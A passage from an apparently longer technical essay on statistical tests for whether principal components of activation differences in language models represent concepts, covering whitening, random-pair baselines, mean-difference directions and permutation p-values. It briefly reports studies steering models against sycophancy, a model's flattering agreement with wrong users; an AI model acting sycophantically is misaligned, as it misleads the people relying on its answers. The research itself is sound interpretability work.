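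Whitening also requires a good estimate of Σ. With 1,000 isotropic vectors of unit variance in 500 dimensions, chance alone spreads the sample eigenvalues from 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening with these eigenvalues would multiply the variance of new vectors by about 12 along one direction and cut it to about a third along another. The estimate needs many more words than dimensions, and it should use the same kind of vectors as the test. For instance, a matrix estimated from vectors averaged over each word's occurrences would underestimate the noise in single occurrences, and whitening would then amplify that noise too much.

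There is also little evidence that whitening brings out concepts. Acharya and colleagues tried to transfer concept directions between languages within the same model. Whitening first worked better than not whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, while a control with the same eigenvalues but random directions did so in 51.0%. This task differs from comparing PC1 shares, but real whitening should have outperformed the control if the vocabulary's covariance set the natural scale for measuring concepts.

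A third remedy is to remove the leading components of the vocabulary before computing the differences. *Kronecker Embeddings* credits this method to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that static embeddings performed better on other tasks without their top components, which mostly encode frequency. It would also have worked for the language classifiers of Holmström and colleagues, which did well without the leading components. But these components can contain part of the concept, as the positive scores for concept pairs in the vocabulary matrix suggest, and they can be important to the model. When Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%, although accuracy barely changed for two of the eight models.

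Removing components also inflates the shares of those that remain. If the removed components held 90% of the variance of the differences, a component with 3% before would have 30% afterwards, although its variance had not changed. The random pairs therefore need the same treatment. A researcher could also adjust the number of components removed until the concept pairs scored higher than the random pairs. Fixing the number in advance, or reporting the results for several values, would prevent this.

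A direction found after whitening also has two counterparts in the original space. If w is the whitened PC1, projecting a whitened vector onto w means taking the dot product of the original vector with Σ^(−1/2)w. Shifting a whitened vector by w means adding Σ^(1/2)w to the original vector. When the eigenvalues of Σ differ by a factor of thousands, these two counterparts can point in very different directions, so a direction that works for measuring a concept may not work for steering.

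In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) avoided all three remedies. They argued that large non-semantic coordinates prevent PCA on differences from working as a general method in contextual models, and that rescaling or removing these coordinates loses information. Instead, they trained a linear classifier to separate pleasant from unpleasant words and used its direction. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, scores based on this direction correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.56 for a cosine-based method. A classifier isn't tied to directions with high variance, but it needs more data than PCA. With ten pairs and thousands of dimensions, it can almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the pairs are random, so only its accuracy on held-out pairs is informative.

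## Does the test work for differences between contrasting prompts?

Researchers can look for a gender direction using existing word pairs, but for truth they have to compare whole statements. As Nguyen and Leng point out, no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in truth, in sentiment or in the behaviour they ask for, and record the model's vector at one token, often the last, in one layer. They then follow the same procedure as for words.

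### Two early methods

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without using labels, whether a model represents statements as true or false. They gave the model each question with both answers, such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No". One of their classifiers takes PC1 of the differences between the two embeddings, as Schouten and Bloem describe in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025).

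Centring the differences helps here. Each difference is yes minus no, whichever answer is right, so the differences all share the contrast between the words "yes" and "no". Suppose the first coordinate encodes the answer word and the second encodes truth. The difference is (3, 1) when yes is right and (3, −1) when no is right. With equal numbers of each, the mean is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PC1 is the truth direction. Centring removed the concept for gender pairs, but here it removes the unwanted word contrast. The mean difference itself would be useless as a truth direction. The questions must be balanced, because if yes were right 90% of the time, centring would also remove 64% of the squared length along the truth coordinate.

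Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used pairs with known labels. They prompted the model to consider how much of a concept is present in a text, or instructed it to show a behaviour or its opposite. They took PC1 of the differences and used labelled examples to fix its sign. People often loosely call this direction a difference of means, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes, but the two can differ.

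Descriptions of the method also vary. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign before PCA, whereas *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* mentions only centring. Random signs don't reliably protect the shared part from centring when there are few pairs, and Zou and colleagues used only six for a test of truthfulness. With six pairs, there is a 22% chance that centring removes at least 44% of the shared part's contribution. Nguyen and Leng observe that the random order slightly changes the PCA direction, which can happen only if the software centres the differences.

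### The same signal at two tokens

Schouten and Bloem tested the first five components on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They read the vectors at two places, the token that gives the answer and the full stop after it. The table shows how accurately PC1 and the best of the next four components each separated true from false.

| Dataset | Answer: PC1 | Answer: best of PC2–PC5 | Full stop: PC1 | Full stop: best of PC2–PC5 |
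|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 57% (PC5) | 56% | 94% (PC4) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 67% (PC5) | 99% | 61% (PC5) |
| Cities | 99% | 63% (PC2) | 51% | 97% (PC2) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 54% (PC5) | 53% | 92% (PC2) |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 58% (PC2) | 87% | 53% (PC5) |
| EntailmentBank | 82% | 58% (PC4) | 86% | 61% (PC3) |
| SNLI | 77% | 77% (PC3) | 81% | 67% (PC2) |
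| COPA | 54% | 71% (PC2) | 49% | 65% (PC5) |
| RTE | 49% | 68% (PC2) | 58% | 66% (PC2) |

For statements about cities, PC1 classifies almost perfectly at the answer but no better than guessing at the full stop one token later, where PC2 reaches 97%. The same happens with the Amazon reviews, and in the comparisons data the signal moves to PC4. The model still represents truth at the full stop, but the differences there vary more in other ways. If PC1 fails to classify at one token, that is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

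Identifying PC2 or PC4 as the right component requires labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Picking the best of four components also inflates the results slightly. Luck in that choice can't explain a score of 97%, but it may have raised the scores of 65% to 71% on COPA and RTE.

Schouten and Bloem suggest that PC1 at the full stop is a direction along which the activations vary a lot overall. If they vary enough, that direction can be the first principal component of the differences even when the two members of a pair are quite similar along it. Full stops are among the tokens with massive activations in Llama models, so PC1 might reflect small variations in the size of those activations, although the paper doesn't test this.

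Their remedy is to look for directions along which the differences vary much more than the activations do. If the rows of D are the differences and the rows of X are the activations from both sides, they replace the matrix DᵀD with

DᵀD − XᵀX.

This amounts to building a re-paired baseline into the PCA, though the paper doesn't present it this way. If each side has an average of zero and we re-pair its members at random, the cross terms cancel on average, so the average of DᵀD is XᵀX. The top direction of the new matrix is therefore the one along which the differences between true pairs most exceed those between re-paired ones. At the full stop, it classified cities with 99% accuracy, and comparisons and Amazon reviews with 93%, without any labels to choose the component.

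The eigenvalues of this matrix also help show whether a dataset isolates one feature. One eigenvalue clearly stands out for the Amazon reviews, but two do for COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top COPA direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem found unpleasant answers ("His guests went hungry") at one end of its most extreme examples and pleasant ones at the other, so the direction seems to represent sentiment. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

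Truth can also involve several directions. In a version of the cities data that included negated statements, the top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the claim was true before negation, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

### PCA against the mean difference

When the labels are known, the mean difference is the obvious alternative to PCA. It does better in most direct comparisons, but the size of its advantage varies a lot.

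In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the mean difference with uncentred PCA on six models and 17 concepts. For each of the 102 combinations, Henry computed both directions from the same training pairs in the same layer. Both were then scored on the same held-out prompts by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example projects further along the direction than a random negative one. The mean difference scored 0.007 higher in one layer and 0.005 higher in another. This advantage is tiny, but it appeared in all six models.

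The typical cosine between PC1 and the mean difference was 0.99, so the choice between them usually mattered little. The mean difference did much better when they disagreed, scoring 0.139 higher on average across the 26 of 204 comparisons with a cosine below 0.90. The averages that Henry gives for separate ranges of cosine imply an overall gap of about 0.028, several times the reported one, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact sizes. The formula mmᵀ + C predicts this pattern. The gap stayed about the same from 10 training pairs to 200. More pairs reduce noise in PC1 but don't remove its bias toward the directions in which the pairs disagree.

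The mean difference can fail too. In Gemma-2-2b, the mean differences from two halves of Henry's 250 pairs had an average cosine of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. The concepts were present in Gemma's activations, since linear classifiers could still detect them. Henry attributes the low cosine to the differences in Gemma being spread over many more directions, and says Gemma may need about fifteen times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable estimate.

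Nguyen and Leng proposed averaging the differences after scaling each to length one:

direction ∝ Σ dᵢ/|dᵢ|.

They derive this as the best estimate under a simple model in which the scaled differences cluster around one direction. It gives every pair equal weight and, unlike uncentred PCA, uses the order within each pair. On a test of truthfulness, its accuracy averaged 62.3% across three sizes of Llama 2, compared with 60.7% for the PCA results of Zou and colleagues. On four other question-answering benchmarks, its average gain ranged from 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA to 5 points on OpenBookQA.

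They report no accuracy for the ordinary mean difference, but it was much closer to their direction than PC1 was, so it would probably score about as well. Zou and colleagues had themselves found that, on a dataset about utility, the mean difference was the best of their methods in two of three kinds of test and among the top two in the third.

Two of PCA's steering failures are less serious than they look because they are sign errors, which a few labelled examples could fix. When Nguyen and Leng added the PCA direction for male to female, "king" became more likely relative to "queen", and the direction for lowercase to uppercase also had the opposite of its intended effect. However, the PCA direction for French to Spanish pushed the model towards uppercase, so reversing it would only push the model away from uppercase.

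The largest gaps between PCA and the mean difference come from *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. Each pair is a correct program and a failed attempt at the same task, and the test is to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing gets 25%. On BigCodeBench, PCA reached 62% to 66% for Qwen, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, while the mean difference reached 71% to 77%. These results used vectors averaged over the whole program and a prompt that didn't mention correctness. On HumanEval, with vectors from the last token, the two methods were nearly equal for Mistral (64.0% with PCA and 64.6% with the mean difference) and OpenCoder (65.5% and 65.4%), but Qwen did better with the mean difference (68.9% and 74.5%).

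Using the mean difference was the only choice in that study that worked better on both benchmarks. The two benchmarks had opposite best token positions, for example. But the study describes centring the differences before PCA, which may explain part of PCA's disadvantage.

The same study tried to make the pairs cleaner by introducing a single bug into each correct program. On BigCodeBench, the mean difference from these pairs distinguished held-out programs from their buggy copies 83.3% of the time. But it picked the correct candidate only 19.6% of the time, which is below chance, while a direction from ordinary failed attempts was right 56.7% of the time. PCA gave similar results, with 81.4% and 20.0%. Choosing the layer on the benchmark raised the 19.6% selection accuracy to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains only part of the failure. Pairs that differ in one controlled way can therefore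 share a clear direction that isn't the concept the researcher wants.

Other comparisons need careful reading because their procedures and data differ. *MAxBench* (2026) applies PCA to the centred activations themselves, without pairing them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found a cosine of only 0.287 between a first component and the mean difference. But their mean difference compares a single prompt about a concept with 152 neutral baseline words, so the result may not carry over to matched pairs. *PoolBench* (2026) includes PC1 of the contrast between positive and negative examples. It also tests a separate method modelled on Zou and colleagues' work, and that method did worse than the mean difference in all three models.

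### Keeping many components

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept many components instead of one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each of 200 multiple-choice questions, they wrote two prompts that state a user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, option A is the answer the user favours, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when no opinion is stated. They centred the differences, ran PCA and kept the top 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

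Chen and colleagues examined the first ten components with the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output vocabulary matrix to find the tokens it makes more likely. At one end of the components, these were words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". At the other end, they were a mix of words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", and rare code tokens, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". Chen and colleagues conclude that the components capture sycophancy alongside noise. The code tokens support the claim about noise. The claim about sycophancy would be more convincing if compared with the same lists for randomly paired prompts, since PC1 of random words in the *New York Times* embedding also produced a list that was easy to interpret.

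Chen and colleagues' method changed the rates of honest and sycophantic answers by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the mean difference. It also gave much smoother control, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between steering strength and honesty, against −0.12 for the mean difference. But this doesn't show that PCA finds a better direction, because the two methods intervene differently. The mean-difference method adds a vector to the activation, while Chen and colleagues rescale the whole activation, and the part inside the PCA subspace more strongly. When they kept only the PCA part, the correlation fell to −0.21.

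### Random partners and shuffled labels

The baseline for word pairs came from random or re-paired words, and the closest equivalent for prompts is to pair them at random within the same template. With the template "The city of X is in Y", a researcher can draw two statements that are both true or both false and subtract one vector from the other. The wording, the token position and any massive activation at the full stop are similar to those in pairs of one true and one false statement, but the truth value doesn't change. If these differences have an equally large PC1 in the same direction, the template explains that component better than truth does.

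The two statements in a truth pair are about the same city, but randomly drawn statements are usually about different ones, so the baseline contains extra variation between cities. Two false statements about one city, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan" and "The city of Paris is in Peru", match a truth pair more closely.

Pairing each true statement with a false one about another city leaves the mean difference unchanged, as re-pairing does with words, so this test shows only whether matching each statement with its counterpart matters.

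A researcher can also shuffle the labels by swapping the positive and negative prompts in a random selection of the pairs. This can't provide a baseline for the size of PC1, because it leaves the uncentred spectrum unchanged and can make a centred PC1 larger than with the true labels. Label shuffling is more useful for testing the mean difference, which depends on the order within each pair. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes shuffled labels, which test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce an effect, from random directions that match the covariance of the activations, which test whether any typical direction would.

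*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used shuffled labels to check steering with the mean difference. Across 109 combinations of settings, the true direction changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while directions from shuffled labels had an average effect close to zero. That second average is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffled directions are as likely to point towards the concept as away from it. Their effects would roughly cancel even if every one lay close to the true direction or its opposite. The spread of their effects is more informative, but the paper used only 20 shuffled directions for each setting.

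Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this problem directly in *SteerCheck*. They computed the mean difference of 128 pairs meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, then drew 320 directions from each of three controls: isotropic noise, random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations, and the same pairs' differences with random signs. They scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

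| Direction | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the true effect | Spread of cosines with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Within the top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The true direction had an effect of 4.23. This was well above the effects of isotropic noise but only just above those of the random-sign directions overall, and it missed the strict significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. A quarter of the random-sign directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the true direction, and the four with larger effects than the true direction all had cosines above 0.80 with it.

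They explain the spread of these cosines with a ratio, A, which is the root-mean-square projection of the differences onto the mean difference, divided by their root-mean-square length. If most of each difference lies along one line, an average with random signs will also lie near that line, pointing one way or the other. Adding more pairs shortens this average but doesn't turn it away from the line. The lengths of the averages are therefore worth comparing before any rescaling. An average of 128 randomly signed differences is only about an eleventh as long as a typical difference, while the average with the true signs is much longer if the differences point in similar directions.

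The ratio A also gives a lower limit on PC1's share of the differences' total squared length. The direction of the mean difference accounts for a fraction A² of that total, and the uncentred PC1 accounts for at least as much as any other direction. For these 128 pairs, A is 0.606, so PC1's share is at least 37%, compared with about 1% for isotropic noise in a model of this size. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and prompt set, A ranges from 0.42 to 0.98, so PC1's share is at least 18% in every case and at least 97% in the highest. Prompt pairs can therefore produce even more dominant components than the ten gender pairs did. None of these studies re-paired prompts within a template, so we don't know how much of that dominance would remain without the intended contrast.

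The behavioural effect doesn't identify the direction precisely either. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the true direction had 73% of its effect, and isotropic noise averaged 26%.

Luo and colleagues then tested what the direction does on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They measured two kinds of score in both Qwen and DeepSeek. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of them when the user was right. In those three cases, the direction seems to make the model oppose the user rather than correct mistakes. They point out that none of the random controls led to this conclusion, which required prompts where opposing the user is different from giving the right answer.

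## How can the test be run on a current model?

The test requires access to a model's internal vectors, so anyone outside the company that built it has to use a model with public weights, such as Qwen3-8B. The procedure for word pairs has five steps.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the word pairs, the layer, the token position, the contexts, the preprocessing and the statistic that will decide the test.
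2. Subtract the vectors in each pair and run PCA on the differences without centring them. Keep the whole variance spectrum.
3. Draw at least 999 sets of random word pairs, each with as many pairs as the concept list. Match their words to the concept words in frequency, part of speech, number of tokens and contexts, and put every set through the same preprocessing and PCA.
4. Keep the concept words but shuffle their partners at least 999 times, leaving each word on its own side of the subtraction.
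5. Leave out one pair, or one type of word, and compute PC1 from the rest. Check whether the left-out differences project in the right order, and do the same for the random sets.

The choice of layer can change the results a lot. Acharya and colleagues scored how concept directions lie relative to the high-variance directions in 17 models. The average score was −0.009 at the input embeddings, −0.17 after the first layer and about −0.30 halfway through the model.

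*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, shows one way to choose the layer in advance. After using layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, the researchers chose the layer at the same relative depth in Qwen3-32B, layer 32 of 64, before looking at its results. PC1 of the role vectors explained 53% of the variance in the smaller model and 46% in the larger one, but the roles kept their order from small-scale to large-scale, so a smaller share in a larger model doesn't mean that the direction has disappeared.

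Anyone who runs the test should also publish the word list. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one of the works they surveyed, and in more than one project the sources contradicted each other.

### Finding matching words

Each concept word needs a pool of replacements with a similar frequency. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) divides the 100,000 most frequent words into ten frequency bands and samples equally from each. A concept list needs narrower bands, with each replacement drawn from the same band as the word it replaces.

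Replacements also need the same number of tokens as the original words, because models often split words. In Gemma-2-2b, several of Acharya and colleagues' word pairs contained split words and produced vectors of length zero, which left 18 of 27 concepts in one of their analyses. A zero difference adds nothing to the PCA, so fewer pairs contribute to the result, and no error message appears.

Contexts are the hardest to match, since random words rarely fit into each other's sentences. One solution is to write sentences that mention a word instead of using it, such as "The next word on the list is *river*, and the one after it is longer." Any word fits there, and the word never comes first in the text, where massive activations are most likely. But a model may represent a mentioned word differently from one in ordinary use, so a result from such sentences may not carry over to ordinary use.

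Drawing more random sets adds little computation. With 2,000 candidate words and 50 sentences, the model has to process 100,000 short texts, whether the researcher then draws 999 sets or 9,999.

Using real words is safer than simulating the differences from a normal distribution with the vocabulary's covariance, although simulation would take even less compute. Real words form clusters that such a simulation leaves out. Quigley estimated how many dimensions a word's nearest neighbours spread over, and got 26 to 27 for GloVe and word2vec, compared with 61 to 71 for simulated vectors with the same covariance. A normal distribution would also miss massive activations.

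### Share, ratio and effective rank

PC1's share of the variance is the natural test statistic because researchers usually interpret that share. The ratio of PC1's share to PC2's shows whether PC1 explains much more variance than the next component. Shares of 40% and 38% suggest that the differences lie near a plane, while shares of 40% and 8% suggest that they lie near a line.

Effective rank summarises the whole spectrum. Del Giudice (2020) explains the general idea as the number of dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the observed ones. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, take the singular values, divide each by their sum to get fractions p₁, p₂ and so on, and define

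effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The result is 1 if all the differences lie on one line, and if the components all have the same variance, it equals their number.

Other authors use the same name for different formulas. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) computes the fractions from the squared singular values, so they equal the variance shares. Qin and colleagues use the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The three formulas give about 8, 4 and 2.5 for the ten gender pairs in the Google News embedding, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula.

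The participation ratio also adds little information beyond PC1's share, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the square of that share. For Qwen3-8B this limit is 3.6, and Qin and colleagues report 3.4. Roy and Vetterli's version of effective rank depends more on the smaller components, so it complements the share better. No version can exceed the number of pairs, so effective rank, like the share, needs to be compared with values from random sets of the same size.

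### Horn's parallel analysis

Psychologists had the same problem with PCA long before word embeddings, and John Horn proposed a solution called parallel analysis in 1965. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes it, the method simulates data with the same variances as the original but no correlations. It keeps the first component if it is larger than the first component of the simulated data, then compares the second components, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't larger. Horn compared each component with the simulated average, while later users usually require it to exceed the 95th percentile.

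*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of 20 ways to choose the number of components, in which parallel analysis and its variants did best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses AI models' benchmark scores, shows how parallel analysis differs from a fixed threshold. In a set of six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49. A traditional rule would keep it because its variance is above 1, but parallel analysis would drop it because the 95th percentile for second components in 10,000 shuffled datasets was 1.92.

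A popular version makes its random data by shuffling each column separately. This doesn't work for difference vectors. Each column holds one coordinate of all the differences, so shuffling it leaves its average unchanged, and every "random" dataset keeps the same mean difference. Dobriban and Owen's algorithm expects centred data, but centring also removes the mean difference from the concept pairs.

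The column shuffle still gives the wrong chance level if every difference is entered with both signs. Doing so makes the averages zero, but shuffling then turns twenty differences and their mirror images into forty unrelated rows. In 4,096 isotropic dimensions, PC1 of those rows would explain about 3% of the variance, half the correct chance level for twenty pairs. A better test keeps Horn's comparison of each component with its counterpart in random data, but uses random word pairs as that data.

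Dobriban and Owen also warn that a very large first component can hide other real ones. This can happen with variance shares because they add up to 100%, so a large first share leaves less for the rest. Suppose the first two shares are 60% and 12% for the concept pairs, and 20% and 15% for random pairs. The second component's share is smaller for the concept pairs, but it makes up 30% of the variance left after the first component, against 19% for random pairs. Subtracting the first component before testing the second avoids the mistake.

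### The p-value

If b of the B random sets have a PC1 share at least as large as the concept list's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The numerator and denominator each include a one because the concept list counts as one of the sets. If the list were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 sets, so its chance of ranking in the top b + 1 would be (1 + b)/(1 + B).

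Many programs use b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this makes p too small and can make it exactly zero. In the paper's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove those.

With 999 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Quigley draws only ten random datasets and reports how many standard deviations the real value lies from the average of the random values. This measure works less well for PC1 shares, because a few random sets with very long differences can inflate the standard deviation, whereas the p-value depends only on rank.

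The same formula works for shuffled partners, but short lists have few distinct shuffles. Five pairs have only 119 other orders, so running them all is simpler. If PC1 is larger for the shuffled pairs than for the original pairs, this shows only that the particular partners aren't what makes PC1 large.

Every random set also has to go through every step, including finding its own direction. Qin and colleagues built an axis from the difference between the average vectors of large-scale and small-scale roles, and the roles' positions along it correlated closely with their levels. When they shuffled the levels and rebuilt the axis each time, the original correlation was no longer significant, because an axis built from shuffled levels also tends to put the roles in the shuffled order.

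Another reason the held-out test needs the random sets is that the results for the twenty left-out pairs depend on each other, unlike twenty coin tosses. If all twenty differences lay along one line and each pointed either way at random, at least 15 of them would project in the right order in 4% of lists, twice as often as with coin tosses.

### Testing many layers

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. If a researcher tested each at the 0.05 level and the results were independent, at least one layer would pass by chance 84% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

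*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which an uncorrected analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, correlating the principal components of every layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some of the correlations reach p < 0.05 even though the model has learned nothing. According to the paper, a standard correction would probably remove them.

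The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of layers. With 999 random sets, the smallest possible corrected value is 0.036 for 36 layers but 0.08 for 80 layers, so an 80-layer model would need at least 1,599 sets to pass at 0.05. Luo and colleagues had the same problem when they first used 100 random directions for three tests at the 0.01 level, because the smallest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03.

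Another correction is to compare the largest observed difference with the largest difference in each of many shuffles. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the feature whose activation differed most between two groups of texts. That feature's difference was 31.55, while the largest differences in 200 shuffles averaged 1.43.

To correct for testing several layers, one would compute each random set's PC1 share in every layer, subtract the random sets' average for that layer, divide by their standard deviation, and keep the set's highest rescaled share. Without rescaling, a layer with massive activations would supply nearly all the maxima. This method accounts for the similarity between layers, so it usually loses less statistical power than multiplying the p-value by the number of layers. Choosing a single layer in advance avoids this loss.

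### Agreement between halves

One can check whether a direction depends on a few pairs by repeating the split-half comparison of PC1 for many random splits and averaging the absolute cosines.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses a milder check, recomputing its scores on 1,000 random subsets that each contain 80% of the words. This is fine for judging how much a score varies, but it would exaggerate the agreement between directions because the subsets overlap. Any two such subsets of a twenty-pair list share at least 12 of their 16 pairs, while two halves of the list share none.

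Agreement between the first principal components from two halves of a word-pair list isn't evidence of a concept by itself. If one direction dominates the model's vectors, the components from two halves of a random list will agree too, so the random sets need the same check.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has twenty pairs from one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions. She decides in advance to run the test on the raw vectors and again after standardising each coordinate by its spread across the vocabulary. All the numbers in this example are invented, except for the chance level of 6%.

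| PC1 share | Raw vectors | Standardised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Concept pairs | 42% | 24% |
| Random unit vectors | 6% | 6% |
| Random word pairs, median | 29% | 11% |
| Random word pairs, 95th percentile | 44% | 17% |
| Random sets that reach the concept pairs' share | 71 of 999 | 4 of 999 |
| p | 0.072 | 0.005 |

The raw PC1's 42% share is far higher than random unit vectors would give, but below the 95th percentile for random word pairs. This PC1 could therefore easily come from a few high-variance coordinates that affect all words. Standardising lowers the concept pairs' share to 24% but lowers the random pairs' shares by more, and only 4 of the 999 random sets reach 24%. Since the researcher ran two tests, the p-value should be doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, which is still small.

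The second result supports only the standardised PC1. Anyone who steers the model with the raw PC1 is using a different direction, which failed the test.

A PC1 share of 24% for twenty pairs corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.2 between the differences. If all the differences agree equally well with one another, and the pairs are split into two halves of ten, the PC1s of the two halves should have a cosine of about 0.7. A much lower value would suggest that a few pairs produce most of the effect.

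Suppose 17 of the 20 pairs project in the right order when each is left out, and 2 of the 999 random sets do at least as well. The p-value is then 0.003, and the list passes both tests. The table shows the conclusion for each combination of results.

| Against random pairs | On held-out pairs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Beats them | Passes | The pairs share a direction that extends to new pairs and is stronger than the model's general structure would produce. It may still be a confound, such as frequency or formality. |
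| Beats them | Fails | The differences vary unusually strongly along one line, but they don't point the same way along it, or a few pairs dominate. PC1 should not be used as a concept direction. |
| Fails to beat them | Passes | The two sides differ consistently along PC1, but its size is no evidence of a concept. It may be a general direction of the model, so the mean difference is worth testing separately. |
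| Fails to beat them | Fails | There is no evidence that PC1 represents anything the pairs share, at this layer and with this preprocessing. The model may still represent the concept elsewhere. |
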